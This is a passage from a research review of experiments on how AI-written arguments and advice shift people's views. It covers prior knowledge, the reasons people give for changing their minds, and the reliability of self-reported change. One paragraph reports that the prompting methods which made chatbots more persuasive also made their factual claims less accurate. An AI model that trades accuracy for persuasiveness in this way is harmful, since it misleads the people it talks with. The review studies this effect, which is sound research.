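Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the AI was correct 77 percent of the time and its advice did more good than harm. The main problem was that people were unlikely to change their minds when correct advice contradicted them. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people switched their answers most often when every AI adviser on a panel agreed. On two of the three tasks, predicting reoffending and judging dating outcomes, people were more accurate when a panel of five agreed than when it was divided.

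A randomised experiment with a more reliable adviser had mixed results, as expected from this reasoning. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. All of them talked freely with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually right and whose own answer was correct on three of the four questions. Half the participants, chosen at random, first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

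Reading both arguments made people move less toward the model's answer. Someone who began 50 percent confident in that answer would have ended at about 74 percent after reading the arguments and 83 percent without reading them. This helped on the questions the model got wrong, but those were a quarter of the total. Final accuracy was 73 percent with the arguments and 69 percent without, and the improvement from first to final answer didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who accepted the model's answer every time would have scored 75 percent.

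Recchia and colleagues also found that confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy among people who had read both arguments, the opposite of the COVID-19 result. The experiment used models now several generations old, and a stronger model might argue better for either the truth or the falsehood.

### Questions without an answer key

An experiment on policy questions found a similar pattern. Song and colleagues' balanced chatbot also changed fewer students' positions than the chatbot that always disagreed. This result doesn't show whether the balanced chatbot protected students from one-sided persuasion, as a second adviser protected people's correct answers about COVID-19. Whether economic growth helps environmental protection depends partly on what a person counts as help, so changes of position can't be sorted into right and wrong. The students who kept their positions may have had good reasons,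 or they may have used the arguments for their own side as an excuse to ignore the others.

Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of their study because a debate might well shift people's views on such questions without necessarily improving their judgement.

Two opposed advisers can help people find the truth because the adviser defending the correct answer usually has better evidence. But when people disagree about how to weigh a shift worker's costs against cleaner air, neither adviser necessarily has that advantage, and the more eloquent one may win. Deliberative polls offer another standard, the views of informed citizens, but those citizens can be wrong too.

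Many policy disputes include claims that can be checked, such as that a congestion charge reduces traffic or that it hurts trade. A study could score people's judgments of these claims separately, then see whether those who became more accurate also changed their position on the charge. If they did, that would be some reason to welcome the change.

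## How prior knowledge and familiarity affect the shift

People who read the same AI-written arguments about a congestion charge can respond differently depending on how much they already know about transport policy. Theories of persuasion give reasons to doubt that people new to the topic will necessarily change their positions more than those who have followed it for years. Experiments with AI have tested this only indirectly, mostly with one-sided material and people's own estimates of how much they know.

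### Why the least informed may not move most

A newcomer may move further because they know fewer arguments, so each new one has more effect. Suppose a person's position is the average of the arguments they know, counting +1 for each in favour and −1 for each against. A supporter of the charge who knows two arguments and one who knows nine, all in favour, both start at 1. One new argument against the charge brings the first down to (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, but the second only to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The better-informed supporter has also probably met the argument before, in which case it may not move them at all.

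Knowledge also gives people counterarguments. Wood, Rhodes and Biek (1995) describe working knowledge as the facts and experiences that come to mind when someone thinks about an issue. People with plenty of it can find the weak point in a message as they read, but they can also recognise a good argument, so knowledge doesn't necessarily make them stubborn. Their response depends largely on whether they want to reach an accurate view or defend the one they have.

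The political scientist John Zaller added an earlier step in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Before people can accept an argument, they have to come across it and understand it. Well-informed people are more likely to do so, because they follow the subject, but they are less likely to accept an argument that conflicts with their outlook, because they notice the conflict. The probability of change is the product of the two steps. With made-up numbers, it might look like this:

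| Knowledge | Takes the argument in | Accepts it after taking it in | Changes position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The middle group moves most, because the least informed rarely take the argument in and the best informed rarely accept it.

An experiment can remove this pattern by showing everyone the arguments in plain language. If all three groups took in the argument with a probability of 0.9, their probabilities of changing position would be 0.72, 0.54 and 0.18, and the least informed would move most. But people with little interest in congestion charges seldom ask a chatbot about them, so an experiment may overstate how much the least informed would move in everyday use.

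Zaller's pattern is also easy to miss. Researchers usually test whether an effect rises or falls steadily with knowledge, which amounts to fitting a straight line. The best line through 0.24, 0.36 and 0.18 falls by only 0.03 from one group to the next. A study could therefore report that knowledge makes almost no difference even though the middle group changes twice as often as the best informed.

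When people see arguments on both sides, the theories differ about who moves and in which direction. In the averaging example, one new argument for each side would move the supporter who knew two arguments from 1 to (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the supporter who knew nine from 1 to (10 − 1)/11 = 0.82. Opponents would move up by the same amounts, so poorly informed people on the two sides would come closer together. In Zaller's account, well-informed people accept the arguments that suit their outlook and reject the others, so the same material could drive informed supporters and opponents further apart. In both cases, the movements of supporters and opponents could cancel out, leaving no net change.

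### One-sided summaries on a balanced page

The most direct evidence on familiarity comes from an experiment with search results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed 12 results: four about health benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o that covered only the benefits or only the harms, and a control group of 396 saw the results alone. Everyone then rated the product or practice on three 6-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial.

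Ratings were 0.38 points higher with a benefit summary than without one, and 0.40 points lower with a harm summary. Benefit summaries had more effect on people who said they were less familiar with the topic. The effect shrank by 0.19 points for each extra point of familiarity on a scale from 1 to 6 (p = 0.003). By that estimate, a benefit summary would hardly affect someone two points more familiar than average. The pattern was similar for people's stated likelihood of consuming the product (−0.20, p = 0.003), but less clear for their support for restrictions (−0.09, p = 0.146).

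Xu and colleagues suggest that the arguments were new to people less familiar with the topic. However, GPT-4o wrote each summary entirely from the results on the page, so the control group could read the same arguments. The summary only made one side more prominent. It may have had more effect on unfamiliar readers because they relied on it as a shortcut, which Xu and colleagues also propose, rather than because its arguments were new to them.

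The results for the harm summaries don't fit the novelty explanation well. The summaries' effect on ratings was not significantly related to familiarity (p = 0.630). Their effect on how likely people said they were to consume the product was, if anything, larger among people who knew the topic better (p = 0.103), which is the opposite of what the novelty explanation predicts.

Both comparisons used the same control group. If the members more familiar with the topic happened to be unusually fond of raw milk or sweeteners, benefit summaries would appear to work less well on familiar people, and harm summaries would appear to work better. Chance is not an especially good explanation for the benefit result, which would remain significant after correcting for the paper's 12 tests of familiarity (12 × 0.003 = 0.036). But the evidence supports an effect of familiarity for only one framing, so it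 doesn't establish a general rule that AI summaries move uninformed people most.

### Attention to the other side

People who know a subject may also choose different things to read. Shi and colleagues compared persona debates with a two-column search tool. They expected people familiar with a topic to pay less attention to opposing arguments, partly because earlier research had linked knowledge with overconfidence. They asked participants how familiar they were with each topic before showing them anything about it, so the reading couldn't affect their answers.

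The results don't establish the claim in their paper's introduction that the debate became less effective at drawing attention to opposing views as familiarity increased. The estimated decline was less than one percentage point of reading time per step on the five-point familiarity scale, and it was far from significant (p = 0.55). Across the two tools, familiarity also had no significant effect on attention to opposing views, and the estimate was that more familiar readers gave those views slightly more of their attention.

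In the interviews, one participant said they chose "a broad mix" of personas for unfamiliar topics. Others looked for opponents when they already had a strong view, and one hoped an opponent might change their mind. Familiarity may therefore lead some people to avoid the other side and others to seek it out, which would leave the average about the same.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether familiarity predicted how far people's positions moved, and found no overall effect. But the test did not account for which side people started on, so it could have missed a substantial effect.

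In the same analysis, the effect of familiarity depended on a person's general tendency to favour confirming information (p = 0.0045). The paper doesn't report which combinations of the two traits went with larger shifts. With four factors, the analysis tested 15 effects, and at least one result this strong would appear by chance roughly 7 percent of the time. The result is a reason to examine the two traits together in another study, but it doesn't show how they interact.

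### Political interest and the knowledge people claim

Other experiments used broader measures of how informed people were. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported or opposed proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before answering, some people talked with a model for three minutes and others didn't. Some models were instructed to argue one side, some discussed the proposal without such instructions, and one was instructed to present both sides.

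Aldahoul and colleagues found that models told to argue a side moved people toward it by 10.6 percentage points compared with models given no such instruction, which had no detectable effect. They also tested whether the models' influence depended on people's interest in politics, the range of news they followed or their familiarity with language models. None of these made a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. They conclude that persuasion was not confined to the least informed, contrary to earlier research suggesting that only uninformed voters are easily moved.

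These measures don't fully support that conclusion. A person can use chatbots every day or follow plenty of news and still know little about tax policy or a particular gun law. Zaller preferred tests of factual political knowledge to people's reports of how much news they follow.

Moderator tests also need many more people than tests of an average effect. Suppose a study estimates its average effect with a standard error of *s*. If the researchers split the sample in half by knowledge, the estimate for each half has a standard error of √2 × *s*, and the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 2*s*. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that informed and uninformed people respond alike.

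The balanced conversations are closer to the use of AI this report examines. People who had one were about as likely to take the conservative side as people who had no conversation (odds ratio 1.03, 90 percent confidence interval 0.84 to 1.27). Each person answered only once, so this result shows only net change. The moderator tests compared conservative-leaning models with liberal-leaning ones, so they can't show whether people who knew more responded differently to a balanced conversation.

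In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked participants beforehand about their knowledge of the specific topic. The 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control has a good effect on the amount and quality of affordable housing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view over three rounds. Among participants who saw no warning about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points.

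The warning's effect did not depend on how much people said they knew, but knowledge could still have greatly reduced persuasion. For example, the more knowledgeable half of participants could have moved 0.8 points without the warning and 0.46 with it, while the other half moved 1.6 and 1.26. These hypothetical figures match the published averages, and the warning reduces movement by 0.34 points in both halves, yet the less knowledgeable half moves at least twice as far. Testing whether knowledge protects people from persuasion would require comparing how far the two halves moved, not how much the warning affected them.

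Everyone in this sample disagreed with the economists, so by the study's standard, even those who claimed to know a lot about the issue were wrong about it. Their claims may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

### Expertise and willingness to think hard

When questions have right answers, researchers can check whether people who claim expertise are more accurate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser, usually a language model, argued for an assigned answer that might be false.

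People who rated themselves more expert in a field were more confident and slightly more accurate in it, but they were no harder to persuade (p = 0.40 across the fields). On probability questions they were easier to persuade, though this was one result among several tests and may be due to chance.

Need for cognition, the disposition to engage in effortful thinking, was a better predictor. Each standard deviation increase in this trait was associated with the adviser persuading people 3.9 percentage points less often. After correction for the ten traits on the questionnaire, this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), but the matching result for changes in confidence remained significant (p = 0.009). Jones and colleagues suggest that a willingness to think carefully about the argument may help people resist persuasion more than expertise does.

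That is plausible, but the study was a weak test of whether expertise helps. Only 3 percent of the ratings were "advanced". The researchers also chose questions that people find difficult, and a trial group of students got 47 percent of them right, slightly worse than guessing between the two answers. A physics course may not help much with a puzzle designed to mislead intuition. The evidence on need for cognition is also correlational, and people who like thinking hard may differ in other ways that help them resist.

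People's knowledge of the particular question seems to have mattered more than their general expertise. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that people whose first answer was right had an 82 percent chance of being talked out of it by a language model if they had been 50 percent confident, but a 60 percent chance if they had been 90 percent confident. Among people whose first answer was wrong, confidence made less difference, with the chance of persuasion falling only from 83 to 77 percent. In the COVID-19 study, however, confident people with wrong answers were also harder to correct.

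People's confidence is a poor measure of their knowledge. When people in these experiments were at least 90 percent confident in an answer, they were wrong 45 percent of the time.

### What a familiarity rating measures

Someone who hears congestion charges mentioned every week may rate the topic as very familiar without knowing what happened to traffic in any city that introduced one. A factual quiz would reveal this, but it wouldn't show whether the person can answer an argument. Researchers could get closer to measuring that ability by asking people to list the arguments they know before showing them any. If a study uses only a familiarity rating, researchers can't tell which of these kinds of knowledge affected how much people changed their positions.

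Familiarity also varies from claim to claim within the same person. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), 749 American adults each rated how familiar they were with the topics of 20 news claims. About 25 percent of the variation in ratings came from some people giving higher ratings than others, and 12 percent from some claims being better known. The remaining 64 percent depended on the particular combination of person and claim. When two people rated the same claims, their rankings were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.15.

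The 64 percent is an upper limit on how specific familiarity is, because each person rated each claim only once, so the figure also includes careless ratings. It still helps explain why general measures such as interest in politics predict so little. At best, such a measure captures the 25 percent that depends on the person, which would give it a correlation of √0.25 = 0.5 with familiarity. A real moderating effect would then look half as large and take about four times as many participants to detect. These figures come from claims about news events, and familiarity with an old dispute such as gun control may depend more on the person.

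Guo and colleagues tested a briefing about the persuasion techniques common in misinformation, which also reminded people that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false. The briefing widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points on a 7-point scale for topics they called unfamiliar, but by only 0.04 points for familiar ones. This fits the idea that outside help matters most when people know little about a topic. However, the result concerns judgements of truth, and the briefing contained no arguments about the claims.

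#### Ratings taken afterwards

Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity only after people had seen the search results, to avoid drawing attention to the topic beforehand. But reading a summary can make a topic feel more familiar, because the reader has just learned about it, or less familiar, because they have noticed how much they didn't know. If people who found a summary persuasive also tended to remember the topic as new to them, low reported familiarity would be associated with large effects even if prior familiarity made no difference.

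Random assignment doesn't prevent this. It makes the groups alike at the start, but the researcher then sorts people by an answer that the summary may have changed. So the less familiar people in the summary group may no longer be comparable to those in the control group.

Guo and colleagues also asked about familiarity after their briefing. They discuss this limitation and report that average familiarity was similar in all their groups. That is reassuring, but the briefing could have changed which claims people called familiar without changing the average. Jones and colleagues asked about expertise at the end of the session, when many participants had already learned which of their answers were wrong. A separate survey a few days earlier would avoid both the contamination and the hint about the study's purpose.

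#### People with no position yet

People who know little about a topic often have no position on it. A study that counts forming a first opinion as a change, as the rap-debate study did, can therefore overstate the effect of familiarity.

Suppose 10 of 100 people familiar with congestion charges are undecided, and 40 of 100 unfamiliar people are. In both groups, 90 percent of the undecided take a side after reading, and 30 percent of the others change their position. The share who change is then 36 percent in the familiar group (9 + 27) and 54 percent in the unfamiliar group (36 + 18). Familiarity appears to make an 18-point difference, although it makes none among people who already had a position.

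People who are unfamiliar with a topic may also answer less consistently. In the earlier example, slips in one answer in ten led 18.5 percent of people to give two different ratings. If people unfamiliar with the topic slip twice as often, 34 percent of them would do so. Without a control group, researchers would mistake that gap for evidence that AI-written arguments have more effect on people who know less. To rule this out, they would need people at each level of familiarity to answer twice without reading anything.

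### Finding out how little one understands

People tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, a mistake psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Asking someone to explain step by step how a zip or a toilet works usually exposes it. The illusion is another reason to distrust self-rated knowledge, and exposing it once seemed to be a way to moderate political views.

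Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked people to rate their position on policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and how well they understood those policies. Some then had to explain in detail how a policy would produce its effects. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower and took less extreme positions. People who instead listed reasons for their view did not become more moderate. The researchers inferred that strong positions rest partly on an illusion of understanding, which explaining a policy can remove.

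In that case, an AI could moderate people's positions just by asking questions, without giving any opposing arguments. It could ask how cameras would identify each car, who would collect the fines and why drivers would switch to buses instead of taking another route. The less people could explain, the more their positions should soften.

Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated two of the experiments in three preregistered studies with more than a thousand participants in all. People again reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions did not become significantly more moderate. The illusion of understanding therefore seems robust, but explaining a policy does not seem to reliably moderate people's positions on it. These failures to replicate are hard to dismiss because preregistration limits how far researchers can choose their analysis after seeing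 the results.

Li and colleagues had people do a writing exercise that separated what they knew about a policy from what they were only assuming. This didn't make their positions more moderate either. Li and colleagues also asked for reasons, so the exercise isn't a replication of the work by Fernbach and colleagues.

People can evidently admit they don't understand how a policy would work and still support it, perhaps because they trust its backers or care about its aim. Someone may support the congestion charge because they want cleaner air, even if they can't explain how it would be enforced. Questions about enforcement would lower that person's rating of their own understanding, but an argument about air quality or who pays the charge might be more likely to change their position.

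## What people say changed their minds, and what experiments on those causes find

People who change their minds about a congestion charge can usually give a reason, such as learning what happened to traffic in another city or considering shift workers for the first time. Researchers can test a cause that people name by giving some people more of it than others. New information is the only commonly named cause with good experimental support, but researchers have hardly tested several of the others.

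### How researchers asked

Shi and colleagues compared a persona debate with a search tool. They interviewed participants for 15 to 25 minutes after they had explored all eight topics, about an hour after they had seen the first one. The interviews focused on how the two tools compared, but some participants also explained why their position had or hadn't changed.

After students had talked to a chatbot and then to a person, Song and colleagues used open survey questions to ask for their impressions of each and the reasons for those impressions. They did not ask the students why their position had changed.

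In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked people more directly what changed their minds. Their 391 British participants each considered a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. On each topic, they rated their position, read three comments from a Reddit forum where people try to change one another's views, and rated their position again. They then ranked the comments by how convincing they were and explained why they had changed or kept their position. People wrote the comments, so the study is only a point of comparison for AI-written arguments.

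Pohl and colleagues collected up to 1,173 reasons, but they mainly wanted to know whether language models could imitate the participants, and drew no general conclusions from them. DeliberationBench has a larger collection. About 3,000 people discussed a policy topic with a chatbot and could explain whether it had changed their views, but Hewitt and colleagues don't analyse the explanations. Wu and colleagues also asked people which aspects of the AI's responses had influenced them, but don't report the answers. Most of the published reasons therefore come from interviews with 40 people, nearly all students.

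### Reasons for changing

The clearest reason people gave in those interviews for changing their minds was a consideration they had missed. One participant changed position on animal testing after a persona argued that technology could produce comparable data without harming animals. The participant said this was "something I hadn't considered initially, and it shifted my stance." Another reconsidered their opposition to violent video games after reading about possible benefits.

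It's hard to tell a missed consideration from new information in answers like these. The first participant may not have known that alternatives to animal testing existed, or may have known but never thought of them as a reason to oppose the tests. A chatbot would need to supply a fact in the first case, but only a reminder in the second.

Several people said the debate was easier to relate to than the search results. They wanted to hear from those a policy would affect, such as teachers and students on banning TikTok in schools. But they didn't necessarily trust these characters more. One participant thought the characters would be biased and therefore less credible than professionals, but that their opinions might still open the participant's mind.

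Of the 27 students who used Song and colleagues' opposing chatbot, 14 described it as helpful, and eight of those praised its reasoning. The paper reports this as 57 percent, but that counts only the 14, and the share of the whole group is 30 percent. The paper doesn't report how many of the eight changed their position. Their praise shows what they liked about the chatbot, which may not be what changed their minds.

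Researchers might also expect people to change their minds because they gain insight into the other side's motives or because they knew little beforehand, but the interviews contain less support for these causes. One participant liked that a persona representing a cosmetics company contradicted itself about animal testing, because a real representative would do the same. That suggests some insight into the other side's motives, but the participant didn't say it had changed their position. None of the participants Shi and colleagues quote said they had changed because they knew little beforehand. One mentioned lack of knowledge as an obstacle, because the search results on an unfamiliar topic were "daunting".

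### Reasons for not changing

People complained that the search tool gave them too much to read, and mentioned medical jargon, unfamiliar words and long documents they had no time to finish. One thought the passage the tool picked from an article made little sense out of context.

Shi and colleagues present some of these complaints as reasons the search tool was less effective at changing beliefs, but the ratings showed no significant difference between the tools for the complaints to explain. Participants may still have been right about what stopped them personally.

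Some participants complained that the debate was vague and repetitive. One said the personas raised possible angles without going into detail, and another couldn't find a clear solution. Later rounds often repeated earlier arguments, and one person swapped in new personas to get fresh ideas. These complaints fit well with the reasons people gave for changing their minds, since a vague or repeated argument offers little that the reader hasn't already considered.

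The person who swapped in new personas had also read the search results beyond the abstracts and found them trustworthy, but still said, "I don't think it's going to affect my opinion". That makes this response more informative than a complaint about jargon. The participant may have held their position for reasons the evidence didn't address.

Three of the students who used the opposing chatbot called it pushy or rigid, and two noticed that it changed its opinions. Song and colleagues don't report whether these students kept their positions.

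Nobody quoted in either study said that the opposing arguments were wrong, or that their own position rested on a religious or moral commitment. People surely do keep positions for such reasons, but they may not have come up because the researchers asked about the tools, and a question about a search tool naturally leads people to talk about things like jargon. Pohl and colleagues asked people why they had kept their position, so the answers they collected, which have not been analysed, would be a better place to look.

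### Disagreement about which arguments are convincing

Participants in the Reddit study often disagreed about which comments were convincing. Some ranked a comment first and others ranked it last, so the average ranks were close to the middle. Different arguments may persuade different people, or participants may have had no strong preference among the three comments and ranked them almost at random. Asking them to rank the comments again a week later would help distinguish these explanations. If people do differ this much in what persuades them, a few interviews can show that an argument persuaded somebody, but not that it would persuade many others.

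Pohl and colleagues also had six language models play each participant. The models received the person's starting position, topic familiarity, demographic details and personality scores, along with the three comments the person had read. The models' rankings were almost unrelated to the participants' own, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. Yet the models' reasons were longer and more detailed than those the participants gave. A detailed explanation of why someone changed their mind can therefore be wrong about what convinced them.

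Pohl and colleagues screened more than 15 predictors of how people's ratings changed, and topic familiarity was one of the few that showed an association. The analysis used signed change, so it links familiarity to whether people moved for or against a proposal. It doesn't show that people who knew less moved further. About one in 20 unrelated predictors would pass the screening threshold by chance.

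### Giving people more information

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, randomly varied chatbots' instructions to test whether information persuades people. In two studies with a total of 14,779 British adults, most participants talked to a model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. A control group discussed a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations lasted about seven minutes and gave only one side, so the studies don't show what people do with a balanced set of arguments.

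In the first study, models told to provide facts and evidence about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models given one of 200 assorted persuasion prompts. The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so this is good evidence that the instruction to inform people changed their positions. The result is consistent with reports from participants in Shi and colleagues' study who said that an argument they hadn't considered changed their minds.

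*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, an earlier article in *Science* (2025) by several of the same researchers, found that models became more persuasive by making many factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. So a person can be right that new information changed their mind even if that information was false.

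Information didn't have the same advantage in getting people to act. In the first study, the information prompt raised the share who signed the petition by 12 percentage points, and the assorted prompts by 13. The second study compared eight persuasion strategies, including appeals to emotion, helping people plan when and how to act, and asking for gradually firmer commitments. Information raised signing by 16 points, the least of the eight, while a combination of all the strategies raised it by 24.

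One explanation is that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. Support rose mainly among those who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, and signing rose mainly among those who had. Existing supporters don't need to learn anything new before signing, and may only need someone to ask them.

#### Correlations across groups, not people

After the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they had learned. These ratings correlated strongly with the effect on support for the petition (*r* = 0.87 in the first study and 0.85 in the second), but not with the effect on signing it (−0.15 and −0.16).

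These correlations, including the 0.85, are across experimental conditions, so they don't show that the people who said they had learned most were the ones who changed most. The first study had 15 conditions (five models with three kinds of prompt each), and the second had eight, one for each strategy. Each condition contributes only its participants' average reported learning and its average effect.

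Suppose three prompts lead people to rate their learning at 40, 50 and 60 on average, and raise support by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points. The correlation across prompts is 1. But among people given the same prompt, those who gave the highest learning ratings may have changed no more than the others. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy.

The difference matters because a reported reason is a claim about one person. The correlations show that groups that found their conversations more informative also changed their positions more. To test whether someone who credits new information probably changed because of it, researchers would at least have to compare learning and change among people in the same condition. That correlation would probably be well below 0.85, because the 0.85 comes from averages over hundreds of people, which remove most of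 the individual variation. Even a strong correlation could arise because people who notice that they have changed conclude that they must have learned something.

With only eight conditions, the correlations are also imprecise. If the conditions are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.36 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.85 and −0.78 to 0.61 for the correlation of −0.16. The relationship between learning and signing could therefore be fairly strong in either direction. The comparison of randomly assigned prompts is better evidence than these correlations that information matters more for positions than for signing.

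Participants also rated how strongly they had experienced each strategy's intended effect, such as emotion or a concrete plan. They generally gave the highest rating to the intended effect of the strategy used in their own conversation. So people seem able to recognise the kind of appeal a chatbot has made to them, though they may not know whether it changed their minds.

### Adding detail and changing the tone

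Wu and colleagues varied the detail and tone of AI responses separately. Each participant saw 24 responses, half about factual claims and half about opinions. Low-detail responses had one fact and one citation, while detailed ones had at least two facts, two citations and two statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or definite ("undoubtedly").

Detailed responses multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4 and moved people 3.7 points further toward the AI's side on the 100-point scale. These estimates are for hedged responses, but the effect of detail didn't differ significantly between tones. The paper gives the average shift as 11.6 points for both levels of detail, which must be a misprint, because the averages for the three tones imply an overall mean of about 13.1. If 11.6 is right for the less detailed responses, the average for the detailed ones should be about 14.7.

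This supports the idea that information changes people's positions, but it doesn't show whether people responded to the extra facts, the named sources or just the longer answer. The estimates also combine factual claims, on which the AI was always right, with opinions, so the effect on opinions alone may be smaller.

After each response, people rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI had influenced their final decision. On average, these ratings were higher where the measured shift was larger:

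| Responses | Average shift toward the AI's side | Average self-rated influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged tone | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Neutral tone | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Definite tone | 13.2 | 61.9 |
| Factual claims | 15.4 | 66.6 |
| Opinions | 10.9 | 54.5 |

The match is weaker evidence than it seems. The slider still showed people's first rating when they gave their second, so they could see how far they had moved just before they judged the AI's influence. The results are also group averages, like the correlations in the petition study, so they don't show that any particular person judged the influence correctly.

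People's ratings of how much they were influenced also matched poorly with how often they switched positions. They felt almost as influenced by the definite tone as by the neutral one, but only the neutral tone produced significantly more switches than the hedged tone. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence discourages people from switching. That might be true, and would fit the complaints about a pushy chatbot, but they don't report comparing the neutral and definite tones directly.

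Hedging had a clearer drawback. People moved away from the AI's side after 22.7 percent of hedged responses, compared with about 17.5 percent of the others.

### Causes with little or no direct testing

The one fairly direct test of trust in the source is DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic misconceptions, in which a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's party cut the average movement by more than a quarter. Distrust can therefore reduce persuasion, but it doesn't always prevent it, and trust is evidently not enough to persuade people. Song and colleagues' opposing chatbot was the least trusted of the three and changed the most positions, and in DeliberationBench people moved about as far with GPT-5 as with models they considered more accurate. A cleaner test would keep the argument the same and change only the source it cites.

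There is less evidence on relatable examples. In Sheen's experiment on kidney markets, stories didn't reliably change positions more than appeals to duty or overall benefit did. Shi and colleagues' personas didn't outperform the search tool either, even though people found the personas easier to relate to. Both comparisons were imprecise, so relatable material may still have a modest advantage.

Nobody has shown that understanding the other side's motives changes positions. In the Agora experiment, students who could hear people explain their views reported more perspective-taking, but the researchers didn't measure whether the students' positions changed.

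It is also uncertain whether an argument has to be new to readers to change their minds. Xu and colleagues found that one-sided search summaries shifted people's views even though every argument in them was already on the page. Emphasis alone can evidently have an effect, and someone who reads such a summary might sincerely say they had learned something new.

Researchers have done even less to test the reasons people give for not changing their minds. The complaint that the search results were too dense may be compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that more detail moved people further, because their detailed responses were still short enough to read quickly, whereas the search tool linked to whole articles. Adding a second statistic to a short answer may help persuade people, while adding 20 pages may put them off. Researchers could test this by giving people the same evidence at several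 lengths, with and without a time limit.

The table compares the reported causes with the closest experimental evidence.

| Reported cause | Closest experimental test | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned an information prompt; Wu and colleagues varied detail | Yes for positions, but information had no advantage for signing petitions |
| A missed consideration | Nobody varied whether the argument was new to the reader | Untested; summaries can move people without adding arguments |
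| Little prior knowledge | Xu and colleagues measured familiarity but didn't vary it | Mixed; only benefit summaries moved less familiar people more |
| A trusted source | DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people about bias | Partly; distrust reduced persuasion, but less trusted chatbots can still persuade |
| A relatable speaker or example | Sheen compared stories with other styles of argument | No reliable advantage found |
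| Seeing the other side's motives | Ravi and colleagues varied access to people's recorded reasons | Untested for positions |
| No change: text too dense, or too little time | Nobody varied length or time with the same evidence | Untested |
| No change: vague arguments | Wu and colleagues varied detail | Yes; less detailed responses moved people less |
| No change: repeated arguments | Nobody varied repetition | Untested |
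| No change: pushy tone | Wu and colleagues varied tone | Unclear; a definite tone moved people further than hedging but didn't significantly increase switches |

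## How far self-reports of a changed mind can be trusted

Someone who reads an AI-written debate about a congestion charge might say, "I was firmly against it and now I'm mostly in favour, because the money would pay for night buses." They are claiming that their position changed, by how much, and why. The first two claims depend on remembering their earlier view correctly. The third depends on knowing what caused the change, which even a perfect memory of that view wouldn't tell them.

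### Remembering an earlier view

People tend to remember their earlier view as closer to their present one than it was. Bem and McConnell (1970) found this among students who wrote an essay against their own opinion on how much control students should have over university courses. Students who felt they had chosen to write it moved toward the essay's position and remembered their original opinion as closer to that position than it had been. Critics objected that some of the evidence came from students who reported their present and earlier views one after the other, which encourages matching answers.

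Goethals and Reckman (1973) used a discussion instead of an essay to change high-school students' views on bussing pupils between districts to integrate schools. The students first gave their views, then met in small groups with others who agreed with them. One member of each group secretly worked for the researchers and argued for the other side, and the students shifted toward that member's position. Later they tried to reproduce their original answers, knowing that the researchers would check, and gave answers closer to their new view than to their old one. None of them said the discussion had changed their mind.

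*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) reports enough figures to calculate the size of the error. The researchers recruited psychology students who had a clear belief about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Some weeks after stating that belief, each student read a text of about 1,900 words arguing for a randomly chosen side. The students then rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and tried to reproduce their original answer on a new sheet.

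In the table, 1 means the student holds their original belief as firmly as possible, 5 means they are unsure, and 9 means they have switched completely to the other side.

| Text | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing, first experiment | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Supporting, first experiment | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Opposing, second experiment | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
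| Supporting, second experiment | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read the opposing text moved 1.79 points. They remembered starting only 0.44 points from their final position, so a researcher relying on their memories would have found about a quarter of the real change.

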